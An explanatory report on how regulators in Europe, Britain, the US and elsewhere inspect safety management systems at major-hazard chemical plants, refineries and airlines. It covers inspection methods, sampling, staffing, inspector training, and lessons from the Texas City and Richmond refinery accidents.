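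Enforcement practice seems to differ widely between countries. From 2015 to 2018 the 28 member states recorded 8,207 coercive measures against Seveso sites, and the Netherlands and Romania accounted for 93 percent of them. Companies elsewhere probably did not comply that much better. Authorities in many countries prefer warnings to formal action, according to the Commission, and they may also have counted measures differently. From 2019 to 2022, nine member states closed a total of 67 sites because their safety measures were seriously deficient.

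European data cannot confirm the expectation that more frequent visits lead to fewer accidents. The Commission cites the low frequency of major accidents as evidence that the directive works, and says it fell to 22 a year in 2019–2022. That rate matches the 87 events published in the EU's accident database for those four years. Of those events, 24 were near misses and only 62 were major accidents, or about 16 a year, though the total will rise as member states finish their investigations. Amec Foster Wheeler tried to compare the EU with other regions but gave up because no country outside the EU collected reports under the same definition of a major accident.

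### Inspectors per site

The Commission does not publish how many inspectors the member states employ, and neither the Hesse plan nor the Düsseldorf plan gives a staff number. If an inspection took an illustrative 100 inspector-hours, Düsseldorf would need about 12 inspectors with 1,000 field hours each to make the 116 visits a year under the ordinary limits, and between four and five to make the 44 visits a year at the authority's maximum intervals. A short-staffed authority therefore has a reason to prefer an appraisal, even if it also believes that ranking sites by risk is the better policy.

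Some authorities appear to be short of staff. Member states must test the emergency plans for the area around upper-tier sites at least every three years, but in 2022 they had missed this deadline for 21 percent of the plans. Most blamed the pandemic, but some cited a lack of people or money. This is indirect evidence about inspections, because the people who test emergency plans may not be those who inspect sites.

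Britain kept its version of the Seveso rules, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, after leaving the EU. The Chemical Safety Board reported that in June 2012 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had about 3,300 staff, including 1,381 front-line inspectors, and that the regulations covered about 950 sites. The ratio of about 1.5 inspectors per site overstates the staffing available for these sites, because the inspectors also covered factories, building sites and other workplaces.

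The offshore figures are more useful because they include only inspectors who worked offshore. HSE had about 105 inspectors for roughly 300 oil and gas installations, or one for every three. At that ratio, the 950 onshore sites would have needed about 330 inspectors, nearly a quarter of HSE's frontline staff. Many onshore sites are much simpler than an offshore platform, so the real need was probably smaller. In about the same year, the EPA had one inspector for every 246 RMP sites.

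These British figures are 14 years old, so they are not a guide to the present strength of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's method has much in common with the German ones. HSE says in *Understanding COMAH*, its guide for operators, that it ranks sites by risk and by the company's performance, and that it visits higher-hazard sites and poor performers more often. Inspectors look at topics that HSE chooses nationally and at issues specific to the site, and score the company's performance.

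Amec Foster Wheeler judged that only Croatia, Greece and Italy had difficulties with key features of the directive in 2012–2014. In *Training course for inspectors of Safety Management Systems* (2013), ISPRA, Italy's national environmental research institute, announced a 36-hour course in Rome for 120 technicians from the fire brigade, ISPRA itself and other public bodies. They were to complete their training by taking part in inspections. Italy now has about 1,000 Seveso sites, so 120 people would be one for every eight sites. However, the trainees had other duties, and the announcement does not show how many went on to inspect regularly.

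### Joint visits

Since countries inspect so differently, the EU needs a way for inspectors to learn what their colleagues elsewhere consider a good inspection. Its main way of doing this is the Mutual Joint Visit programme, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre started in spring 1999. According to *The Mutual Joint Visit Programme on Inspections under Seveso II* (Wood, 2004), the programme was meant to help countries that were still building their inspection programmes and to make the demands on companies more consistent across the EU.

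The first visits were general introductions to how the host country inspected. From 2005 the programme moved to workshops on single subjects, such as petroleum storage, explosives, ageing plants and lower-tier sites. The Joint Research Centre's *The Mutual Joint Visit Programme for Seveso Inspections* lists 17 of these workshops up to 2024. Two dealt directly with safety management systems, in Germany in 2010 and in Italy in 2014.

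A workshop usually takes place in a government office or a hotel. Practising inspectors attend in person because the organisers consider online participation unsuitable, and two or three industry representatives may join them. Participants often complete a survey about their own practice beforehand. At the workshop, they hear presentations, including accident case studies, and work through prepared questions in small groups. The Joint Research Centre uses the results to write a report on good practice that inspectors in every country can use.

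*MJV Tool Kit* (Wood, Vetere Arellano and Van Wijk, 2013), a guide for host countries that the Centre has since revised, recommends small workshops of about 50 participants, about 30 of them from abroad. Each country normally has one guaranteed place and can send a second person if there is room. A country that took only its guaranteed place at all 17 workshops would have sent 17 inspectors in about 20 years. Germany, with about 3,760 sites, has the same guarantee as Malta. The organisers estimate that a workshop costs the host only €3,000 to €6,000, so money is not the main obstacle.

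Participation is also voluntary. Under Article 20, member states are only to "encourage" their authorities to exchange experience. Inspectors can pick up a good question or checklist from other inspectorates at the workshops, but they mostly describe their methods to each other, so the workshops do not test whether two national teams would find the same faults in the same plant.

The countries also have no common measure for comparing their inspections. The Commission mentions a shared definition of inspection indicators as one of the tasks for the joint visits and its working group on inspections. In January 2025 it adopted a simpler reporting format that puts more weight on standardised numbers. Member states will first use it to report on 2023 to 2026, with reports due in 2027.

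## How inspectors assess a management system on site

The number of visits a site receives is a poor measure of how closely inspectors examine it. OSHA's most comprehensive method is still the 1992 PQV inspection, which has three parts: programme, quality and verification. Later methods are narrower versions of the same approach.

### The steps of a PQV inspection

The inspection begins with a meeting in which managers explain the plant's processes using flow diagrams. They describe how the company meets each part of the PSM standard, who is responsible for it and which records would prove it. Inspectors then ask for access to 13 sets of documents, from hazard analyses and training records to the last two audit reports. They copy a document only if they see a possible violation and need evidence.

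Inspectors take a short walk through the plant before they read much documentation. They look for corroded or leaking equipment, pipes that could be hit, and control rooms close to hazardous units. They also note the position of relief devices, which open to let fluid escape before pressure can burst a vessel. The workers' representative can point out weaknesses in the company's programme.

The team leader next chooses one or more processes to examine in depth and records the reasons. Relevant factors include the age of the unit, its chemicals, its accident history, current maintenance work, the number of people nearby and the company's own ranking of its processes for hazard analysis. This choice limits the rest of the inspection, because the inspectors verify the company's programme mainly through these processes.

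For most parts of the standard, inspectors use a checklist covering records, site conditions and interviews. For equipment maintenance, they check that each test record gives the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number and the result. They compare a sample of equipment with the limits in the company's technical information. They interview engineers and maintenance workers separately, and one suggested topic is whether someone could accidentally disable a relief device, for example by closing a valve upstream of it. If an engineer describes a safeguard that the maintenance workers have never heard of, the inspectors have found a gap they would not see in the records.

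Inspectors answer each question yes, no or not applicable. A "no" normally leads to a citation, and OSHA normally treats any violation of the PSM standard as serious. Inspectors judge the management system through many small decisions, each of which they must document and may later have to defend, and they do not give it an overall grade.

The checklists have the most questions on subjects that are easiest to break into separate facts. Inspectors have 38 questions on permits for welding and similar hot work, such as whether the permit is dated and whether someone is watching for fire. They have 12 on management of change, none about whether the company's review reached the right conclusion. An inspector could probably have answered yes to most of those 12 for Chevron's 2006 review, which left the corroding pipe at Richmond in service.

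### Following one change through the plant

OSHA told inspectors to trace a single event through the whole system rather than only work through separate checklists. Its example is a valve that no longer meets the applicable code. The manufacturer has stopped making that type, so the company must choose another, which requires a management-of-change review. The new valve may need different operating steps, in which case operators need training. A contractor installs it, which involves a partial shutdown, a hot work permit and a safety review before restart. Afterwards the company must update its technical information, hazard analysis and maintenance procedures.

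OSHA estimates that one valve can affect 11 parts of the standard. Inspectors check a sample of those parts, which always includes the operating procedures, the hazard analysis and the training.

OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), the instruction for the long refinery inspections, gives inspectors more specific questions about one kind of change, an increase in the flow through a unit. If a refinery has raised the flow through a distillation unit from 30,000 to 33,000 barrels a day, an inspector who traces the change might find the following.

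| Stage | What the records show | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An approved form with a technical reason for the change | Operators confirm that the flow rose after the approval |
| Hazard review | A tick beside "relief system adequate" | The attached calculation uses the old flow of 30,000 barrels |
| Drawing update | A revised drawing with a larger pump | The pump in the plant matches the drawing |
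| Training | Signatures from all the operators | Two operators on the night shift give the old operating limits |
| Start-up | A signed safety review dated 14 June | The control room log shows the higher flow from 12 June |

Anyone who compares two dates can find the fault at start-up. The inspector will find the training fault only by talking to operators, including those on the night shift. To find the fault in the hazard review, the inspector has to open the calculation and know that a higher flow can overload the relief system. This fault is the most dangerous of the three because the relief system protects the unit when everything else has failed.

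The inspector would then look at the unit's next hazard analysis. OSHA does not expect the hazard analysis team to repeat the relief calculation, but the team should have checked whether the existing one was valid for the actual flow. If the team did not, the same mistake has passed through two separate checks. OSHA told inspectors to consider citing every applicable provision in such a case, because the parts of the standard work together as a safety net.

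Tracing from the form misses any change made without one. The Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes several such changes at a Texas refinery where an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. The explosion involved a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects what the relief valves release. At this unit, the drum vented straight into the air.

- In 1994, drawings of the unit showed several new pipes connected to the relief system. BP gave the Board no record that anyone had reviewed their effect on safety.
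- In 1997, the refinery replaced the drum and its stack and listed the work as a replacement in kind, which the standard exempts from review. The old stack had an inside diameter of 36 inches, and the new one had an outside diameter of 34.
- In 1998, a hazard analysis recommended locking a valve on the drum's overflow line open. Staff chained it open without reviewing what else that would do.

An inspector can find changes like these by working backwards from drawings, equipment and work orders to the approvals. Each revision of a drawing should have a matching form unless the company replaced a part with an identical one. A chain on a valve is a reason to ask who approved it. For its refinery inspections, OSHA also had inspectors request a list of three years of work orders, which they could compare with the list of approved changes.

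A completed form may still be based on a bad method. The refinery's policy required a review before anyone placed an office trailer near a process unit. Staff placed ten trailers close to the unit that later exploded, and did no review for nine of them. For the tenth, a double-wide, they completed the form and ticked off the siting check, but the Board found that they had done no significant hazard analysis.

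The refinery's siting method also excluded a building from further study if its occupants together spent less than 200 hours a week in it, averaged over a year. Suppose 20 people use a trailer for 40 hours a week during a two-month maintenance period. They spend 800 hours a week there, but the weekly average over the year is 800 × 2 ÷ 12, or about 133 hours, so the method excludes the trailer. All 15 people who died were in or around trailers. An inspector who checked only that staff had followed the method would have found nothing wrong with such a calculation.

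### What the question lists changed

By 2007 OSHA had concluded that the PQV method was too open-ended to use at every refinery. A decade later it acknowledged that it had made "very few" PQV inspections since 1992. It had also found that refineries and large chemical plants tended to have extensive documents that staff did not follow, so it told inspectors to concentrate on what staff did in practice.

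In the refinery programme, OSHA gave inspectors narrower questions, each with a list of the provisions that might have been violated if the answer was "no". After a "no", the company could still show that it met the standard in another way. Inspectors also began to ask managers, at the first meeting, which catastrophic accidents could happen at the plant and what would prevent each one. The answers gave them a list of safeguards to check. They also learned something about the system when a manager struggled to answer.

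OSHA wanted inspectors to use the listed factors to choose a unit, without spending a long time searching for the most dangerous one. It noted that one of the last major refinery disasters had happened in a unit that people thought was among the safer ones.

The sampling of records became more exact. In 1992 inspectors were to review a "representative number" of items, without further definition. In 2007 they asked for lists and drew from them:

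- training records of five operating staff, one of them a supervisor
- one safety review carried out before a start-up
- the design basis of five relief devices
- five sections of piping
- up to six pressure vessels

OSHA inspectors chose vessels at random from among the most hazardous. They drew one from the three oldest in the selected unit, another from the three at the highest pressure, another from the three at the highest temperature, and so on. This prevented the company from steering them towards its best equipment and focused the sample on vessels that were more likely to fail.

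Small samples find common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If 20 percent of training records are faulty, the chance that at least one of five random records is faulty is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If 5 percent are faulty, the chance is 23 percent. Small samples therefore suit the assessment of a management system, because a procedure that people routinely ignore will leave many faulty records, but they are a poor way to find a single pipe that is about to burst.

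Besides the fixed list of questions, inspectors used a second one that OSHA expected to change every two to four weeks. They could download each version about a week before it took effect. If a question did not apply to the unit, they replaced it with the next one from a reserve list, so a simple unit did not get a shorter inspection.

In the 2017 programme for all chemical sites, inspectors use only the changing list. If the area director lets them expand the inspection, they can use the older question lists, either the fixed refinery list or the 1992 checklists. The PQV method therefore remains as an aid for inspections that have already found problems at the company.

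Specific questions make inspections shorter and more consistent, but OSHA has to anticipate the problems. For example, asking about increased flow will uncover a neglected relief calculation but not a chained valve. Inspectors may still cite other hazards they see, although a shorter visit gives them less time to notice any.

### Assessing a safety case before the visit

In Britain, by contrast, the company must first send inspectors a document arguing that its operations are safe. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, assessors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accept the facts in the document as stated and test whether its arguments meet the legal requirements. They check whether the company has removed hazards at source where it could before relying on alarms and procedures. An offshore installation may not operate until HSE has accepted its safety case.

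Deficiencies in the document shape the plan for inspecting the site. If a company claims that a gas detector will shut a valve within seconds, the inspector can plan to check the detector, its test records and the valve. An OSHA inspector has to learn which safeguards matter at the first meeting, from the managers whose work is under inspection. However, a well-written document can mislead the British assessor, and only the visit can show that the detector works.

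The Board reported in 2014 that a typical new offshore safety case took 100 to 300 hours to assess. HSE planned to assess 100 offshore cases for 2013 and 2014. If all of them had been new, the work would have taken 10,000 to 30,000 hours. That is equivalent to 5 to 15 of the about 105 offshore inspectors each spending 1,000 hours a year on it for two years. The actual total was probably lower, since some cases would have been revisions of earlier ones. These hours do not include inspecting the installations.

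In 2014 the Board wrote that each of about ten British refineries receives planned inspections lasting 80 to 150 days every year, attributing the 80-to-150-day figure to its 2007 report on Texas City. The inspection team consists of regulatory inspectors and specialists in process safety, mechanical engineering, electrical systems and instruments, and human factors.

The Board's 2014 wording allows two readings. If the figure counts days of one person's work, at eight hours a day, each refinery received 640 to 1,200 inspector-hours a year. If it counts calendar days with five people present, each received 3,200 to 6,000. The lower range seems more likely, because the higher one would require about 18 to 34 full-time specialists for ten of Britain's 950 major-hazard sites. Even on the lower reading, a British refinery received about as many inspector-hours every year as an American refinery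 received once, in the campaign that began in 2007.

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, also inspects against the safety case, and the Board describes two kinds of inspection. In a field inspection, inspectors check that the control measures in the safety case exist and work. In a themed audit, they ask a series of questions about one organisational topic. NOPSEMA says it carries out at least two planned inspections a year at each normally staffed installation.

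### Aviation's four levels

Aviation regulators commonly rate each part of an airline's or maintenance company's safety management system as present, suitable, operating or effective. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this scale can distinguish a procedure that staff follow badly from one that they follow well but that does not reduce the risk. The table applies the scale to the refinery's procedure for managing changes and compares the scale with the PQV method.

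| Level | Meaning | Evidence at the refinery | Closest PQV step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The company has documented it | A written procedure and a form | Programme |
| Suitable | It fits the company's size, activities and risks | The form requires a relief calculation when flow rises | Quality |
| Operating | Staff use it and it produces results | Staff complete the form for each change, before start-up | Verification |
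| Effective | It achieves its purpose | Reviews catch dangerous changes, and managers stop or alter them | No direct equivalent |

The PQV method partly covers effectiveness, because inspectors ask how the company evaluates and improves each part of its programme. But the checklist answer depends on what the standard requires, and for a change it requires only the review. Chevron's procedure in 2006 would have reached "operating" on the aviation scale, because staff used it and it produced a decision. An assessor who knew that the company had set aside its own specialists' advice would have had grounds not to rate it "effective".

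The scale also gives a regulator a record of progress. If an airline moves from "present" to "operating" in two years, the ratings show its improvement more clearly than two lists of citations would. However, assigning a rating takes more judgement than citing a violation. Proving that a procedure is operating but not effective is much harder than proving that a start-up review has the wrong date, so a company facing a penalty will probably dispute the rating more often.

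### Whether two inspectors would agree

Inspection results are useful for comparing companies only if another competent inspector would have reached roughly the same result. OSHA's instructions did not include a test of this. In 1992 OSHA asked its regions to report on how useful the checklists were, how accurately OSHA had targeted sites and how many resources each inspection used. For the refinery programme, it collected data on citations, units inspected and the number of earlier incidents. Neither evaluation required a second team to inspect the same unit and compare findings.

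A test of whether inspectors reach the same answers would have to look beyond the share that match. Suppose two inspectors separately answer the same 100 questions, and each answers yes to 90 and no to 10. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even if they agree on 86, only three of their ten "no" answers are the same. Each would cite the company for ten violations, seven of which the other would not cite.

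Judgements of the same kind of equipment can differ widely, as they did over the blowdown drums at Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board reports that in 1992 OSHA cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, because relief valves in one unit did not discharge to a safe place. Amoco replied that it had analysed the equipment under the American Petroleum Institute's guide to relief systems. OSHA withdrew the citation in a 1994 settlement and made no follow-up inspection, although the settlement allowed one. After the 2005 explosion, OSHA cited BP for a wilful violation of the same regulation over the drum in the unit that exploded.

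OSHA may have settled for reasons unrelated to engineering, so the settlement can't be treated as an independent inspector's second opinion. The case still shows a mistake that a whole industry shared. The 2005 accident began when a vessel was overfilled with liquid. The guide covered 16 possible causes of excess pressure but not that one, so two inspectors who relied on it could have agreed and both been wrong.

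The company's own checks also missed that hazard. Neither its first hazard analysis of the unit nor any later revision identified that overfilling a tower could send liquid out of the drum. The refinery should also have completed a study of the unit's relief valves before it finished the first hazard analysis in 1993. A project team noticed in September 2002 that the study did not exist, and the refinery had still not finished it when the unit exploded. A refinery that audited itself every three years, as the standard requires, would have had about three chances to notice sooner.

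A 2003 BP audit of the refinery reported overdue maintenance inspections and major risks that nobody had addressed. The audit was accurate, but managers did not correct enough of what it found to make the plant safe. The Board investigated this refinery because of the accident and did not examine similar plants without one, so this case cannot show how often audits fail.

A regulator would have to compare many sites over a long time to learn whether sites with good ratings have fewer accidents. The European Commission's figure of 22 major accidents a year at about 11,000 Seveso sites works out to 0.2 percent per site per year. Suppose a regulator rates 1,000 such sites and splits them into a better half and a worse half. Even if the better half has half the accident rate, ten years of data would contain only about 20 accidents, perhaps 7 in the better half and 13 in the worse. If the two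 halves had the same accident rate, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

Leaks and near misses are more common and could provide an answer sooner. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority has collected such indicators from offshore sites since 2000 and from onshore sites since 2006. The authority noted a fall in reported hydrocarbon leaks offshore between 2007 and 2010. It had only eight onshore facilities and judged it too early to see a trend there. A regulator that wanted to test its inspectors' ratings against leaks would need many more sites, and companies that report leaks honestly would look worse than those that do not.

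### Structured questions and paired inspectors

Defenders of these inspections can reply that clear criteria and a second inspector remove much of the disagreement. There is good reason to expect this from clear criteria, because two inspectors can check the same file to answer "Did the company review the relief system when it raised the flow?", whereas each might apply a private standard to "Is the relief system adequate?" OSHA also makes inspectors document every "no", so a supervisor or a court can see how they reached it.

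The higher violation counts in the refinery campaign suggest that the lists helped inspectors find violations. The counts are weaker evidence that two teams with the same list would find the same violations, because the team leader still chooses which unit to inspect and whether to look further.

A second inspector helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each has a 60 percent chance of noticing a fault, independently of the other, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 percent. The gain shrinks if both took the same courses and rely on the same industry guide, and it disappears for a hazard that the guide omits. Pairing an engineer with a human factors specialist should catch more than pairing two engineers, though neither specialist can then confirm the other's technical judgements.

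Most inspection teams divide the subjects among their members, so only one person judges each subject. OSHA's less experienced inspectors work under a qualified colleague, who directs them and catches beginners' errors but does not repeat their work.

A regulator could measure how well inspection teams agree by having two teams inspect a small share of sites separately and then compare their answers. At OSHA's 2017–2020 rate of chemical inspections, repeating one in twenty would add only about nine inspections a year. The comparison would show which questions produce different answers and need rewriting.

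## What inspectors need to know to judge management

To judge a safety management system, an inspector needs engineering knowledge of the process, auditing technique, an understanding of human and organisational factors, and the standing to challenge senior managers. Engineering knowledge matters because two inspectors with the same question list will reach different answers if only one of them understands corrosion.

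### Engineering knowledge

Crude oil contains sulphur compounds that react with the iron in steel at roughly 230 to 430°C and slowly thin the pipe wall, a process called sulfidation corrosion. It occurs at every refinery that processes crude oil, and it thins ordinary carbon steel much faster than high-chromium steel. It caused the 2012 pipe rupture at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Chevron's hazard analysis of the unit had not identified sulfidation corrosion as a hazard.

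An inspector without this knowledge would not have noticed the missing hazard, because the form doesn't show what was left out. An inspector who knew how refineries fail would have looked for sulfidation early on, then asked for the pipe materials and the latest wall thickness measurements. Chevron's own specialists had already proposed controls, so the inspector needed less knowledge than they had, just enough to ask what they had recommended.

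### Auditing technique

An auditor knows which records to sample, how to check a summary against the originals, whom to interview, and how to record what the inspection did not cover. For its 2013 report, the EPA Office of Inspector General watched EPA inspectors at a fertiliser plant that had reported two processes involving ammonia. The inspectors reviewed the records, toured the plant and found a process that the company had left out of its risk management plan, an omission that an ammonia expert would not have noticed from the plan alone.

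Experts can also audit badly. Southwest Airlines acquired 88 aircraft from foreign carriers, and the airworthiness checks on them should have taken three to four weeks. AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk* reports that designees, whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises to act for it, approved 71 of the aircraft on the day they received the documents, relying on summaries from the airline. The designees presumably knew aircraft well, but they couldn't find unrecorded repairs by reading summaries.

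### Human and organisational factors

Inspectors need to understand how workload and instructions shape behaviour. Suppose three mechanics at an airline, in three different months, sign for a check they have skipped. An inspector with this understanding will ask what the three had in common instead of treating them as careless and accepting retraining as the remedy. The inspector may find that the check takes an hour while the shift plan allows 40 minutes. If nobody changes the plan, the mechanics will probably skip the check again even after retraining.

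FAA inspectors often seem to miss this kind of fault. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, quoted by the aviation news service AIN (2026), took recurring complex safety problems at airlines as a sign that inspectors have trouble identifying systemic hazards. Inspectors did not consistently search past records for repeat violations, and an inspector who treats each violation as new cannot see that the fault lies in the shift plan.

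### Standing to challenge managers

An inspector would need to ask the manager who decided to replace only a short section of pipe at Chevron whether the reason was cost, time or an honest engineering judgement. An inspector who deals only with the plant's safety staff will probably not learn that someone senior overruled the specialists.

Training can prepare inspectors for that conversation, but they also need their agency's support afterwards. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that FAA inspectors worked in an intimidating environment and that senior FAA officials apologised to the airline for "heavy-handed" inspectors. After such an apology, an airline has less reason to answer inspectors' difficult questions.

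### What regulators require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed scheme of the regulators compared here. Its *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), in force since June 2025, gives staff 24 months to qualify. The clause that sets this deadline requires completed training and does not mention a degree.

A trainee works through a journal that lists courses, private study and supervised tasks. After the basic journal, the trainee may carry out limited inspections under close supervision. The trainee then completes a general journal, followed by a technical journal for one speciality, such as fire protection or cybersecurity. A board of managers and inspectors assesses the candidate before a senior official certifies the qualification. Assessing safety culture is a separate speciality with its own journal, which an inspector who qualifies in fire protection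 does not have to complete.

Much of the work in these journals is practice in judgement. NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023) sets eight topics for private study, including how to decide whether equipment can still do its job and how serious a finding is. It provides four scenarios for practice in rating the seriousness of findings. NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) lists "personal and interpersonal effectiveness" as an area of competence, along with technical expertise, law and regulatory practice.

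Resident inspectors, who work at a reactor site, can qualify by a newer route in which an experienced colleague watches them perform each task and decides whether they meet the standard. The NRC lists formal courses that supervisors can use to fill gaps in trainees' knowledge. Before a trainee starts the apprentice phase, a supervisor goes to the site and observes, among other things, how the trainee deals with plant staff at all levels. In the final assessment, the trainee performs selected tasks under pressure in a simulated environment, which is the closest any of the schemes comes to testing whether an inspector can challenge a manager.

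To lead a PSM inspection, an OSHA inspector must have completed three courses and taken part in six earlier inspections. Because this requirement doesn't specify what the trainee did on those inspections, regional or area managers decide whether each one counts, based on its complexity, the time the trainee spent on it and the parts of the standard it covered. A trainee learns more from inspecting a refinery than a warehouse. Inspectors with two courses and three inspections may assess every part of the standard under a qualified leader. OSHA's criteria don't include an equivalent of the NRC's board.

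By 2019, at most about 205 federal staff and 88 state staff could have met the three-course requirement, based on training figures in the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019). OSHA had trained 411 federal staff in process safety management, with an average of 2.0 courses each, and 293 state staff, with an average of 1.6. The federal staff had therefore taken about 822 courses. If everyone took at least one, 411 courses remain, and each person who completed three took two of these, which gives the limit of about 205. The same calculation gives about 88 for state staff. The real numbers were probably lower, because some people will have taken exactly two courses. The totals also include staff who advise employers and do not inspect, and the figures are seven years old.

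The EPA's requirements for leading an RMP inspection were lighter in 2013. An inspector needed at least 24 hours of health and safety training, a general course for EPA inspectors, a three-and-a-half-day course on the RMP rule, and self-study. The inspector also had to review two completed reports and take part in three inspections with a senior colleague.

The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG) includes 19 aviation authorities, among them the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Its *Safety Management System Inspector Competency Guidance and Training Programme Outline* (2024) lists nine competencies for inspectors. Seven, including technical expertise, communication and critical thinking, are the same as for any aviation safety inspector. For the other two, systems thinking and risk management, the guidance gives 20 specific behaviours. For instance,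 an inspector should be able to tell whether a deficiency comes from a single failure or a systemic one, and recognise business practices that may signal higher risk.

The guidance is for inspectors who already have the basic competencies, so it does not explain how a management auditor could become an aviation inspector. It does not set a required level of performance, though SM ICG provides a separate tool for assessing inspectors. Each authority decides whether to use the guidance.

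| Scheme | Training | Supervised practice | Check on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reactor inspectors (2025) | Basic, general and technical journals within 24 months | Tasks listed in the journals | Qualification board, or a practical assessment for resident inspectors on the newer route |
| OSHA team leaders (2017) | Three courses | Six PSM inspections | Managers decide which inspections count |
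| EPA RMP inspectors (2013) | Health and safety, a general course, a 3.5-day RMP course | Three inspections | Training records |
| SM ICG guidance (2024) | Outline in four parts | Left to each authority | Separate assessment tool |

Britain inspects its refineries with teams of different specialists, so no inspector needs all the expertise required to judge management. But someone has to combine the team's findings. If the mechanical engineer finds a worn valve and the human factors specialist finds tired maintenance staff, neither finding alone shows that the valve is worn because the staff are tired.

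### What audits of the EPA found

For its 2013 report, the EPA Office of Inspector General contacted the 15 RMP inspectors, a third of the total, who lacked documented proof of the minimum training. Two confirmed that they had not completed it. Another two had never had a senior colleague to learn from because they had started the programme themselves. The other 11 said they had completed the training, and most of them could list inspections or certify their own study afterwards. For most of the 15, the problem may therefore have been poor records rather than poor training.

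The finding about supervisors may matter more. Six of the 12 had not met their own minimum requirements, and two of those six did not know about some of the requirements. Supervisors were supposed to have accompanied a lead inspector on at least one inspection so that they could judge the quality of inspection reports, which is hard for someone who has never seen an inspection.

Of 29 inspection reports on high-risk sites, 25 did not identify the site's processes and 24 did not mention employee interviews. Many findings in the reports were based on whether documents existed rather than on the condition of the plant. The inspections averaged 29 inspector-hours on site, while OSHA was spending about 1,000 hours per refinery in the same period. The EPA's own review in 2011 found that some inspectors had reportedly covered the whole checklist alone in half a day or less.

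Even the inspections that the auditors watched covered little. At a gas processing plant with about 100 vessels, inspectors had about eight hours, which would have been too little time for a better trained team too. They checked six vessels and samples of those vessels' records. If five of the 100 vessels had been faulty, a random sample of six would have had about a 27 percent chance of including at least one. An emergency shutdown during the visit also prevented any interviews.

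The Inspector General did not test the inspectors' knowledge or the quality of the courses. EPA OIG's *EPA Has Developed Measures to Improve Training for Risk Management Program Inspectors* (2016) confirmed that the EPA had clarified the training rules, appointed someone in each region to audit training records, and required contractors to meet the same standard. But the auditors again did not check whether inspectors had become more capable. On the aviation scale, they established that a training system was present. This is like assessing a refinery's training programme by checking certificates without speaking to any operators.

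### What audits of the FAA found

A March 2015 FAA rule required airlines to have safety management systems. In 2020, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) published an audit of the FAA's oversight of Southwest, *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks*. According to Claims Journal (2020), the auditors found that inspectors did not evaluate whether airlines had adequately addressed the risks in these systems. AirlineRatings reports that this was because the FAA had not told inspectors how to evaluate an airline's risk assessments or safety culture.

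An audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines, published in February 2026, found that some inspectors did not know they could ask for the airline's safety management records (AVweb, *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*). The FAA office overseeing United also had 33 percent of its posts vacant and high turnover among inspectors. The FAA had not fully carried out earlier recommendations about overseeing safety management systems. AP reports that a lack of training in how to use United's safety data kept inspectors from fully evaluating trends in risk.

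Teaching inspectors about their right to see records should take less time and money than teaching them engineering. But AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* reports that airlines are reluctant to hand over records, because the law does not always protect those records from Freedom of Information Act requests. An inspector who knows the rules may still be refused, and then needs the standing to insist.

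The auditors found in 2025 that FAA maintenance inspectors overseeing SkyWest, a regional airline, did not always follow the agency's guidance on handling violations. Behm (2026) told Congress that this could confuse the airline about how serious a risk was. The FAA also had no formal process for handing over work when managers in that oversight office changed, so it lost institutional knowledge. A regulator can therefore train each inspector well and still lose what they learned about a company. DOT OIG recommended that the FAA train managers and inspectors to identify systemic hazards, and that it set clear procedures for settling disagreements between inspectors.

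Each of these audits covers the office that oversees one airline. The auditors chose Southwest after a complaint and a serious accident, and United after a series of safety incidents, so other offices may do better. But similar findings at several airlines over six years make it unlikely that only a few individuals are at fault.

### Must the regulator match the industry?

The Chemical Safety Board's investigators wanted California to have refinery inspectors with skills like the industry's. They pointed to Britain, Australia and Norway as examples, and thought California's inspectors were less well equipped. They reasoned that a company must convince the regulator that its risks are low enough, and an inspector who cannot follow the engineering will accept a confident answer.

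This comparison cannot separate the effect of the inspectors' skill from the effect of the law, because those countries have both specialist inspectors and safety cases. No single inspector can match the expertise of a large refining company, which employs separate groups for corrosion, relief systems and process control. Requiring equal expertise makes more sense for a team or agency, and for the hazards that can cause a disaster. Even then it is expensive, because the agency has to compete with the industry for the same engineers.

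The alternative is to train generalists and have specialists on call. A generalist can see that a review is unsigned, that operators have never heard of a procedure, or that a violation has recurred. These faults look much the same in a refinery as in a cold store. OSHA's system is close to this model. Its inspectors can ask a team of experts in Salt Lake City for help with toxicology, equipment failure and engineering. Outside experts may also join an inspection and advise on any part of the standard, even if they have not taken OSHA's courses.

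Sending generalists who can call in a specialist works only if they know when to call. Suppose a budget pays for either 20 inspections by specialists or 50 by generalists, and the hazard analysis at each site omits one serious hazard. Specialists find the gap 80 percent of the time, so they find it at 16 sites. Generalists find it only if something prompts them to call a specialist, who also finds it 80 percent of the time. To reach 16 sites, generalists must call at 20 of the 50, or 40 percent (50 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16). If they call at 10 percent, they find the gap at four sites. For faults that generalists can recognise alone, their 50 inspections will almost always find more than the specialists' 20.

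The numbers are invented, but resident inspectors in US meat plants missed many incomplete hazard analyses, which suggests that untrained generalists call too rarely. This does not show how trained generalists would do.

Specialists on call also need to know something about the site. ARSA, a trade association of aircraft repair companies, summarises an Inspector General's report on an FAA programme that uses inspectors from other regional offices to help monitor an airline. Many inspectors were reluctant to do some of the work because they did not always have training in that airline's operations. The process for requesting help was also burdensome, which gives busy inspectors a reason not to ask.

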